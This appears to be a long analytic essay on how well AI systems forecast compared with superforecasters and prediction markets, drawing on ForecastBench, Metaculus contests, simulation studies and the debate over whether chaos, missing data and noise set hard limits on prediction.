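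Parity seems to have come a few months earlier than that. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and in July the institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them overall. Cassi's system was the best of these, and on market questions it was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. The superforecasters were still ahead of it overall, but if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a lead at least this large about 41% of the time. The figures for the leading systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were 14% to 16%, so a real human advantage over those systems is more plausible.

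The Forecasting Research Institute cautioned that the statistical link to the 2024 human forecasts becomes less reliable with time, and that the ranking may shift as more questions resolve. It also said that the margins of error overlap so much that the results are more consistent with AI and humans being equal than with AI being ahead. It announced a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026 but had published no results from it by early December.

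Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has objected more strongly. In *Not So Fast*, it complains that the human score dates from 2024, while AI systems keep improving. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, it says the superforecasters had many questions, little time and no chance to work in teams, although teamwork usually makes them more accurate. About eight people answered each question, whereas the company normally uses at least 16. Meanwhile, AI developers now know exactly which data series the questions come from.

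These objections are reasonable, despite the company's commercial interest. ForecastBench therefore compares AI with good forecasters working quickly on their own, and a well-run team might still do better than AI. Its questions also have horizons from a week to ten years, but only a fraction have resolved, mostly the shortest. The human round took place in July 2024, so none of its three-year forecasts can resolve before July 2027.

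### What the market price was worth

ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price along with each market question, so a system can do fairly well by repeating that price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, tested whether any of 527 entries was more accurate than the market price. 442 were significantly less accurate. None was reliably more accurate after correcting for the number of tests, a correction needed because a few of 527 entries will look good by luck. The two strongest were Cassi's system, with a Brier score 0.022 better than the market's, and the superforecasters, 0.017 better. Other people had singled out both before Dominus ran the tests, so the evidence for these two is stronger than the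 corrected result suggests.

The test was also harder than Dominus's headline implies. It compared forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, but the price given in the question was ten days older and less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 instead of 0.077. On the leaderboard, 69 of the 273 entries beat the older price, though Dominus didn't test how many did so by luck.

Most of the skill of ForecastBench's own basic models came from the market price. Dominus reports their accuracy on a scale where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. They scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9. These models had no access to news, so the result shows that a language model working from memory has almost no skill on current events, but it is little evidence about systems that can search.

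A forecaster can reason well and still fail to beat the market, because competition may have left little to add to the price. But the leading AI systems may owe some of their accuracy to the humans who set the prices. According to Good Judgment, the *Financial Times* found that an AI system was about as accurate as the market at predicting US interest rate decisions. By its own explanations, the system relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

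### Professionals against bots

Each season, Metaculus asks people and bots the same new questions, so it doesn't have to rely on an old human baseline. Ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answer about a hundred questions, and the bots can't see their forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten best bots using their results on other questions, so that it doesn't choose bots that were just lucky on the questions they share with the Pros. It then combines the forecasts within each group.

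The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. It is the average difference between the natural logarithms of those probabilities, multiplied by 100. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column illustrates each score with a yes-or-no question on which the Pros gave the correct answer a 70% chance, and shows the chance the other team would have given it.

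| Season | Bots' score | 95% interval | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 63% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 59% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 70% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the summer score and a p-value of 0.935. The interval in the table is a rough calculation from that p-value. The two teams may be equally good, but either could be ahead by several points.

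The bots made no clear progress during the first four contests and then caught up within a year. In spring the Pros were more accurate on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots did better on numerical questions, though there were only 21 of them, and worse on the rest.

Individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. Combining bots improves their forecasts a lot. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots made the forecasts worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

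The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest with about fifty questions, open to anyone. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, and a Preseen system came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives the standings for the summer Cup on 20 August, while it was still running. A bot called laertes led with 661 points, followed by two humans with 621 and 588. The bots cassi and manticAI came next with 557 and 533. AI systems held five of the top ten places.

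The Cup is too short to rank forecasters reliably. Only two of the humans in the spring top ten were in the top ten partway through the summer, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to about 40th. The head-to-head contests are better evidence because they use more questions and compare teams chosen in advance.

### Where the gains came from

Some of the improvement came from better base models, the general-purpose language models inside these systems. Newer models can produce better forecasts because they have usually been trained on more recent text and reason better. Simulations can separate these effects because they give every model the same facts, and no model has been trained on the outcome.

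Lee and colleagues ran city-building, strategy and epidemic simulations up to a chosen moment and gave 24 models a written report of the situation. They then replayed each simulation about a thousand times from there to find the true probability of each event. They scored each model on its excess error, the part of its error that a forecaster who knew those probabilities would avoid. Across all the tasks, the models' forecasting performance had a correlation of 0.86 with their general ability on other benchmarks. Since the models had the same facts, the more capable ones forecast better because they reasoned better.

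In spring, Metaculus ran 65 bots with the same prompt on real questions and compared their scores. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 8.9 with a large reasoning budget and 6.2 without it, using the same news service. GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 at its high reasoning setting and 6.5 at the default. The margins of error overlap, but both results suggest that some of the error on these questions was due to limited computation. On Metaculus's scale, Claude's gain of 2.7 points is like raising a forecast from 70% to 72% for an event that happens.

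Scaffolding has become more important as more developers use the best models. Simple bots run by Metaculus finished in the top ten in every tournament until spring 2026, when none did. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress in base models. This estimate doesn't separate the effect of better information from that of better method, because a scaffold may search for more facts, check the reasoning or average more forecasts.

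Wider search mainly adds information. Winning bots used about 1.7 research sources on average and the others used 1.0, though the winners' developers may simply have put more work into everything. No single search provider gave a consistent advantage. In a more direct test, removing search from the AIA Forecaster during a live trial made its Brier score 3.6 times worse.

Whether a forecasting error is limited by information or by computation depends on how much work the forecaster can do. An AI can reduce errors that look information-limited for a busy human by finding and reading more of what is already public. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, says its system read Amharic election results in PDF files from Ethiopia's election board for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. Few human forecasters would have had time to find and read those documents. He says a model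 can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

Recalibration improves forecasts without adding facts. Metaculus found that it lowered the Brier score of bots' yes-or-no forecasts from the first half of 2025 by 0.016. That is about as large as the gap between AI and superforecasters on ForecastBench in early 2026, although the two figures come from different questions.

Developers can also train a model directly on forecasting. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120b, to forecast news events 7 to 90 days ahead, using five scoring rules as rewards. Most versions improved on the original. With the same training questions, training with the Brier score produced the best Brier score and the best separation of events from non-events, while training with the logarithmic score produced the best calibration.

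### Does AI accuracy fall with the horizon?

AI forecasts presumably become less accurate at longer horizons, but nobody has published a live test that measures the decline over years. There is no AI equivalent of the IARPA tournaments' comparison of forecasts at 100 and 300 days, and no test at all for horizons of three to five years. Questions in the Metaculus contests resolve within a few months. ForecastBench asks about several dates for each dataset question, so it could eventually show how quickly AI forecasts lose accuracy.

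Live tests over shorter periods have had mixed results. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,367 events from prediction markets and asked models for forecasts at several points before each event resolved. All the models received the same news and prices. Some beat the market when the event was further from resolving, but the market did better close to resolution because the models were slower to absorb new information.

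*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) scored AI forecasts of economic statistics against the consensus of economists surveyed by Bloomberg, with zero meaning equally good. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from −0.029 for the final forecasts to −0.132 for those made a day before publication, which put it below a simple statistical model. GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B hardly changed and stayed close to the consensus.

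Other researchers have found that AI forecasts get worse in the years after a model is trained, even when the model can look up news. Time since training is different from the forecast horizon, which is how far ahead the model is predicting. A model with old training data may be bad at predicting even next week, and retraining it would help.

The simulations provide the longest horizons. In the city-building game, the models' average excess error on numerical questions rose from 0.028 for forecasts three game years ahead to 0.050 for forecasts ten game years ahead. In the strategy game, it more than doubled as the horizon grew from 30 to 150 turns. Because excess error leaves out the randomness of the simulation, these increases come from the models' mistakes. The total error of real forecasts would also include uncertainty about the future, which grows with the horizon.

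One of those mistakes was underestimating how far things could grow. Outcomes should exceed a good forecaster's 75th percentile about 25% of the time, but at 150 turns ahead they exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time. Lee and colleagues found the same mistake when they gave the models historical data on US measles cases, so it isn't limited to the game.

A simple rule based on how much other games had changed was far more accurate than any of the models. Its excess error was 0.07, compared with 0.40 for the best model. The rule had an advantage because the models saw only the early part of a single game. Most of them also ran at their lowest reasoning setting, and no humans took part. The results therefore don't show whether the best AI systems lose accuracy faster than superforecasters do.

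### Conditional, rare and unusual questions

Most questions in forecasting contests are about whether something will happen, but governments more often want to know what will happen if they adopt a policy. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions, and they expected to have a better measurement within a few months.

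In the strategy game, Lee and colleagues asked models for a forecast, revealed one true fact about what happened later, and asked again. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction in 86% to 94% of cases. But they often moved them by the wrong amount, so on average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones.

The models did better at predicting the effects of vaccination in a simulated epidemic, where all 23 models that gave complete answers beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. But without vaccination, only seven of 24 beat a forecast calculated from standard epidemic equations and the facts in the written report. The other 17 had enough information to make a better forecast.

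The models also overestimated rare events. In the city-building game, each model's average forecast for a set of rare events was between 5% and 30%, but the events happened in only 1.5% of replays. Some of this overestimation comes from Lee and colleagues choosing events that had turned out to be rare in the replays. Even a calibrated forecaster who didn't know the true probabilities would tend to overestimate those. Forecasts as high as 30% are harder to explain this way, and more capable models overestimated less.

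AI progress is unusual in that both human and AI forecasters have predicted it badly. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year. AI went on to solve one. One miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but he says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Models and superforecasters may both rely too much on past rates of change when the rate is increasing.

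Nobody has a comparable record for questions about whole societies over several decades. Researchers can still look for errors in such forecasts by checking whether they are consistent with one another. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) calculates how much a bettor could be guaranteed to win by trading at a model's stated probabilities. If a model gives a 25% chance that a share price will fall and a 30% chance that it will fall by more than a tenth, a bettor could buy a $1 bet on the first for 25 cents and sell a $1 bet on the second for 30 cents. The bettor would make at least 5 cents whatever happened, because whenever the second bet pays out, so does the first.

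Andrews and Sarkar applied this test to forecasts about share returns and found substantial incoherence, which could become ten times worse when irrelevant details were added to a question. Better reasoning could remove these contradictions without any new facts. Researchers can find them in a forecast for 2050 without waiting for the outcome, although even perfectly coherent forecasts can be wrong.

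## Whether a more capable forecaster could push the limits back

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within months. Some researchers expect them to stop improving near that level, because they think most of the remaining error is irreducible. Others think people are still far from the limit, or that a capable agent could get what it wanted without forecasting very well.

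### Elections and protein folding

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the most testable version of the pessimistic case. They think AI far outperforms people at chess because people calculate slowly. They argue that unavoidable error is high in geopolitical forecasting and that people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They do not say how much allowance to make for minor human flaws such as poor calibration.

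A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that people have previously mistaken their own limits for limits of the problem. Human accuracy in predicting protein structures levelled off at about 40% before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. AI has also proved theorems that mathematicians had worked on for years. The reply argues that speed wasn't the main obstacle in either case.

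However, protein folding and theorem proving are limited largely by computation. A protein's amino acid sequence mostly determines its shape, and a theorem follows from its axioms, but nothing a forecaster can look up today determines the result of an election two years away. AlphaFold is therefore weak evidence that AI will forecast elections much better than people do. It is a better reason to doubt that the record of human forecasters shows how accurate forecasts can be.

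### Chaos and compound growth

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that intelligence becomes less valuable as the forecasting horizon lengthens. A sophisticated forecaster can easily beat a simple rule over short horizons, but further ahead every forecaster's error approaches that of the rule, so extra ability helps less. Barak and Edelman imagined a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a company run entirely by AI. They doubted that the AI chief executive would give the second company much of an advantage.

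They also cited Swedish army tests, in which future chief executives and politicians had lower cognitive scores than people in professions such as medicine. This is weak evidence because boards and voters also choose leaders for charisma and contacts, which lowers the leaders' average score even if cognitive ability helps them do the job. The tests also can't show how much an ability far beyond the human range would help.

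Heninger and Johnson argue from physics that no mind could do some tasks well, because even unlimited computing power can't make up for imprecise measurements of a chaotic system. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which might make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. The claim about manipulation is doubtful, since fraudsters manipulate people without predicting exactly what their victims will do.

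Another problem with the argument from chaos is that, taken alone, it would rule out plans that people have carried out, such as going to the moon. Chaos rules out some plans, but it doesn't show that people have already found most of the plans that work.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the argument applies to economies at all. In a typical chaotic system such as the weather, the state stays within fixed bounds. The starting point eventually stops mattering, and only long-run averages remain predictable. But wealth and technology have no upper bound that matters on the relevant timescale, and they have kept growing instead of settling around a fixed average. So an early lead can last or grow.

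Suppose two firms start out equal, but one grows 2 percentage points a year faster on average. Random events also change the gap between them, with a standard deviation of 10 points a year. After $t$ years the expected gap is $2t$ points and its standard deviation is $10\sqrt{t}$, so the chance that the faster-growing firm is ahead is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2t}{10\sqrt{t}}\right) = \Phi(0.2\sqrt{t}),$$

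where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 58% after one year, 84% after 25 and 98% after 100. The winner becomes easier to predict with time, even though the exact size of each firm becomes harder to predict.

Barak answered that one can split the future into a trend, which a fairly simple rule captures, and a chaotic part, which is noise in the long run. He added that complicated rules are generally more sensitive to noise, so simple rules should account for most long-run accuracy.

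For example, suppose a forecast depends on 21 yes-or-no facts, and the forecaster has an independent 5% chance of being wrong about each. If the outcome depends on whether most of the answers are yes, the forecast will be right about 86% of the time. If it depends on whether the number of yeses is odd, the forecast will be right only about 55% of the time, because a single mistake reverses the answer.

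Barak's answer is a good reason to doubt that an AI would win through elaborate plans that no human could follow, but it doesn't remove the advantage Kosoy described. Anyone can predict that the faster-growing firm will probably lead, but this doesn't help the slower firm grow. Firms grow partly through better engineering and software, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at both. Their main defence is that people will have such AI systems too. The outcome would then depend less on foresight than on who has the best tools and how well they use them.

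### Missing data

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks AI will fail at many predictions because it lacks the data. In *The AI Calculation Debate*, Sunstein (2024) argues that AI could not have predicted in 2006 that Barack Obama would win the presidency in 2008, or in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide star. Such outcomes depend on an enormous number of facts and on how people influence one another. The title refers to an older debate about whether socialist planners could gather enough knowledge to run an economy.

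According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, Sunstein draws on a 1964 essay in which Friedrich Hayek, an economist who opposed central planning, wrote of the "actual impossibility" of predicting what a sufficiently complex system will do. Sunstein accepts that AI could give accurate probability ranges for some of these outcomes and that the ranges may narrow as AI improves. But he expects little narrowing on some questions, and the description of his book *Imperfect Oracle* (2025) presents the limits as lasting.

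In his examples, he expects more than a good forecaster would promise. If the facts available in 2006 supported a 10% chance of Obama winning, 10% was the best possible forecast, and it was more useful than 1%. Looking only at surprising winners makes any forecaster seem bad, just as looking only at recession years makes economists seem too optimistic.

A limit caused by missing data can also move when people collect more data. For a coin flip, one of Sunstein's examples, a good enough camera could supply what is missing. Hit songs, which he mentions in a talk reported in Harvard Law School's *What AI's good at and what it's not*, are a stronger example of a limit on prediction. The Music Lab experiment produced different hits from the same songs, so knowing everything about the songs would not have been enough to predict the hits.

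### Acting instead of predicting

An agent that can intervene often has less need of a distant forecast. Suppose a quantity starts on target and moves by a random amount each day, with a standard deviation of 1. A forecast for 100 days ahead has a typical error of $\sqrt{100} = 10$. Now suppose a controller measures the quantity every day and removes half of its deviation from the target. The deviation then follows

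$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + e_{t+1},$$

and its standard deviation never rises above $1/\sqrt{1 - 0.5^2}$, or about 1.15. The controller hasn't predicted any of the random movements, but anyone who knows about the controller can now forecast the quantity 100 days ahead with an error of 1.15 instead of 10.

Corrections have to remove a larger share of the error when a system is chaotic. If errors grow fivefold between corrections, as they do between bounces in pinball, each correction has to remove more than 80% of the error to stop it growing. But small pushes can also have large effects in a chaotic system, so a controller who understands it well may need little force. Sometimes it is easier to keep the system out of its chaotic region, as a good pinball player does.

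Keeping options open can also replace some foresight. Suppose a company must choose between two technologies that are equally likely to succeed, and the right choice is worth $100 million. Choosing now is worth $50 million on average, and a perfect forecast would raise that to $100 million. If the company can instead develop both for a year for an extra $10 million and then choose the winner, it gets $90 million. That is $40 million more than choosing now, or 80% of the gain from a perfect forecast, and the company doesn't have to predict which technology will succeed.

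Small advantages also add up over many decisions. An agent that wins 51% of even bets will be ahead after 10,000 of them about 98% of the time. Poker programs profit this way even though they can't predict the next hand. However, competition tends to remove such advantages from markets, and governments make too few independent decisions about whether to go to war for a small advantage to add up.

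Steering a system is much harder when opponents resist, as in a war. A rival who can observe and react more quickly may be able to undo an intervention without being nearly as intelligent as the agent that made it. The agent also has to keep watching and intervening, because a chaotic system will drift off course once the agent stops. This requires access, money and authority, which intelligence alone doesn't provide. An AI that only answers questions could still influence events through the people who act on its answers, which raises the same problems as other forecasts that change their own outcomes.

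### How close people are to the ceiling

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) introduced the BIN model, a way to estimate why human forecasts go wrong. The model separates three causes of error. Bias is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Missing information is everything relevant to the outcome that the forecaster hasn't picked up. Noise is variation in forecasts that has nothing to do with the outcome.

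They illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. A forecaster who knows nothing else should give a 25% chance that both land heads. If the forecaster learns the result of the first toss, the forecast becomes 0% or 50%, and this variation reflects information. If the result is from an unrelated toss and the forecaster doesn't realize it, the forecasts vary just as much, but the variation is noise. A forecaster who wrongly thinks each toss has a 60% chance of heads is biased and says 36% instead of 25%.

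In the model, an event happens if the sum of all past and future signals about it, $Z^*$, is positive. The forecaster acts on an imperfect impression of that sum, $Z$. If $Z^*$ has a variance of 1, then

$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}[Z] - \mathbb{E}[Z^*], \qquad \text{information} = \text{Cov}(Z, Z^*), \qquad \text{noise} = \text{Var}(Z) - \text{Cov}(Z, Z^*).$$

Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 would allow perfect forecasts. Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project, using yes-or-no forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known. "Yes" always meant a change from the status quo.

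| Forecasters | Bias | Information | Noise | Actual Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.02 | 0.19 |
| Trained teams | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Superforecasters | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Ordinary forecasters were clearly not near the ceiling. In the model, roughly half of their error came from noise and a quarter each from bias and missing information. Individual superforecasters weren't at the ceiling either, since their forecasts still contained some noise. About ten days before questions closed, they also became more biased than the ordinary teams, because they underestimated the probability of change. Satopää and colleagues suspect some were trying too hard to win the tournament.

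We can also use the model to estimate how much superforecasters could improve without new information. The table's estimates for superforecasters imply an expected Brier score of about 0.13, which is worse than their actual 0.08, so only the proportions are useful. Removing all their bias and noise would lower the expected score to about 0.10, leaving more than three quarters of the error until they acquired more information.

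Teams can remove much of the noise in their forecasts by averaging them. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) found that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex methods of combining forecasts also reduced bias and made better use of information. A good team's forecast may therefore be close to the best possible with the information its members have gathered. This gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is mainly about teams.

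But nobody knows how much of the missing information was obtainable. Part of the gap between 0.60 and 1 comes from events that hadn't happened yet and secrets that no forecaster could learn, and part comes from public documents that nobody read and implications that nobody worked out. A better forecaster could reduce the second part, but the BIN model doesn't separate the two. The model's estimate of noise may also include systematic errors that it doesn't describe, though Satopää and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results.

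AI forecasters also make avoidable errors. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* used the BIN model to compare versions of a language model trained with different rewards. Training with the Brier score improved forecasts mainly by increasing information, while training with the logarithmic score also reduced noise. Two other rewards increased noise, which cancelled part of the gains. Training a language model doesn't change the events it forecasts, so some of what the BIN model measures as information is probably skill at using available facts.

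### What parity shows

Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies the rough parity seen in late 2026, but steadily improving AI would also reach parity before passing human forecasters. We can't tell from the latest results which is happening. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.784 for the change in the Metaculus bots' score between spring and summer 2026, so the bots may have kept improving or may have stopped.

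Some signs suggest that AI has room to improve. In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported that 17 systems ranked above superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard of questions generated from data series. These questions favour systems that can quickly look up data and calculate base rates, so they are a weak test of political judgement. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that its system was less accurate than prices in large prediction markets. Combining the two was more accurate than using the prices alone, so the prices did not reflect all the usable information.

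De Neufville also thinks AI forecasters are not close to their ceiling, because some of their flaws should be easy to fix. For example, they can't always read web pages that people can. His inference seems reasonable, despite his work with Preseen.

Scott Alexander proposed using AI's forecasting ability as a test in Astral Codex Ten in July 2026. If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and then levels off, he wrote, the human level may be special in some way, and Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about other skills such as persuasion. If AI goes far beyond the best humans, we should worry that it will do the same in other skills. He expected a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two.

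A large and lasting AI lead over human forecasters would refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. A plateau would be harder to interpret. AI learns from human writing and often has access to market prices that humans helped to set, so it might level off near human accuracy even if better forecasts were possible.

A small lead could also take a long time to detect. Suppose AI's Brier score is really 0.005 better than that of the best humans, and the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected lead becomes statistically significant only after

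$$\left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.1}{0.005}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ questions}.$$

The Metaculus contest has about a hundred questions a season, so it would have to run for 15 seasons. Simulations like those of Lee and colleagues are also useful because they directly measure how far a model is from the ceiling. The models often fell well short of it, but a simulated city may be much easier or harder to forecast than a real one.

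### What computing, data and power would each change

The causes of unpredictability respond differently to more computing, more data and more power to act:

| Cause | More computing | More data | More power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of small errors | Improves the model | Adds time, but with diminishing returns | Corrects errors before they grow |
| Later shocks | Helps little without new facts | Reveals some shocks early | Prevents or cushions some shocks |
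| Missing facts about people | Makes better use of existing records | Helps if it covers plans and circumstances | Changes some of the outcomes |
| Reactions to forecasts | Helps find a forecast that stays correct | Shows how people respond | Selects among possible outcomes |
| Competition | Gives an edge until rivals catch up | Gives an edge until rivals get it | May move prices against the trader |
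| Hidden intentions | Improves inference from behaviour | Reveals decisions already made | Changes what opponents want to do |
| Deliberate randomness | Doesn't help if the randomness is good | Doesn't help until the choice is made | Makes the choice matter less |

More computing can produce better forecasts from the same data, as machine learning has done for rain. But no amount of computing would reveal a tax rise that the government hasn't announced or hinted at. Someone who learned of the plan could forecast the resulting price rise, and a finance minister could prevent it by cancelling the tax rise.

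Extra data about individuals can be much more useful than extra computing. In the Dutch births contest, a survey that asked people about their plans helped with prediction, but it couldn't show which couples would conceive in a given month. Someone able to provide fertility treatment could change some of those outcomes.

Data about opponents is less dependable because they can react to its collection. A government that learns of a spy may change its plans or feed the spy false ones. Better inference from behaviour has a similar weakness, because an opponent who knows about it can act to mislead. Power over an opponent can make its intentions matter less. For example, a government has less reason to cheat if inspectors can enter a weapons site at any time.

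Power can also make a random choice less important. If a general tosses a coin to choose between two roads, an opponent with enough troops can guard both without knowing which one the general will take.

Discoveries are an unusual case because a more capable AI can sometimes get around Popper's argument about future knowledge by making the discovery itself. AI has recently done this with several famous problems in mathematics. But this helps only the people who have the AI, and everyone else now has to forecast a world in which discoveries arrive sooner.

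### A world with more capable agents

AI could therefore make the world harder to forecast while becoming better at forecasting it. There is little direct evidence for this yet, but several of the mechanisms already exist in other settings.

One is speed. In the earlier example of a series that keeps 90% of its deviation at each step, a forecaster can predict 43% of the variance four steps ahead but only 8% twelve steps ahead. If each step is a round of decisions and responses that takes three months, a one-year forecast covers four rounds. If AI agents shorten each round to a month, a one-year forecast covers twelve, so an equally good forecaster can predict much less of what will happen in a year.

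AI agents can also hide their plans better than people who try to be random without help, because an agent can use a random number generator. But an opponent with a copy of the same AI model could run it thousands of times to see how it usually responds. The agent's owners would then have to keep its instructions secret or make it randomise more.

Many agents relying on similar models could make the same mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.87, across five categories of question, between the biases of language models and those of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release. This suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training data, though five categories are too few to establish this firmly. If they did, a person who consults a model may have a mistake falsely confirmed instead of corrected. When thousands of people or agents act on the same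 mistake, their errors add up instead of cancelling out.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that the effects of AI depend on billions of choices about how to use it, including by people who want to cause harm. Better measurement today can't determine how those choices will turn out, because most people haven't made them yet.

Financial markets already have some experience with fast automated agents. In the Flash Crash of 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that automated high-frequency trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sharp fall. These halts give traders time to find out what is happening before prices move again, though they don't make the next crash easier to predict.
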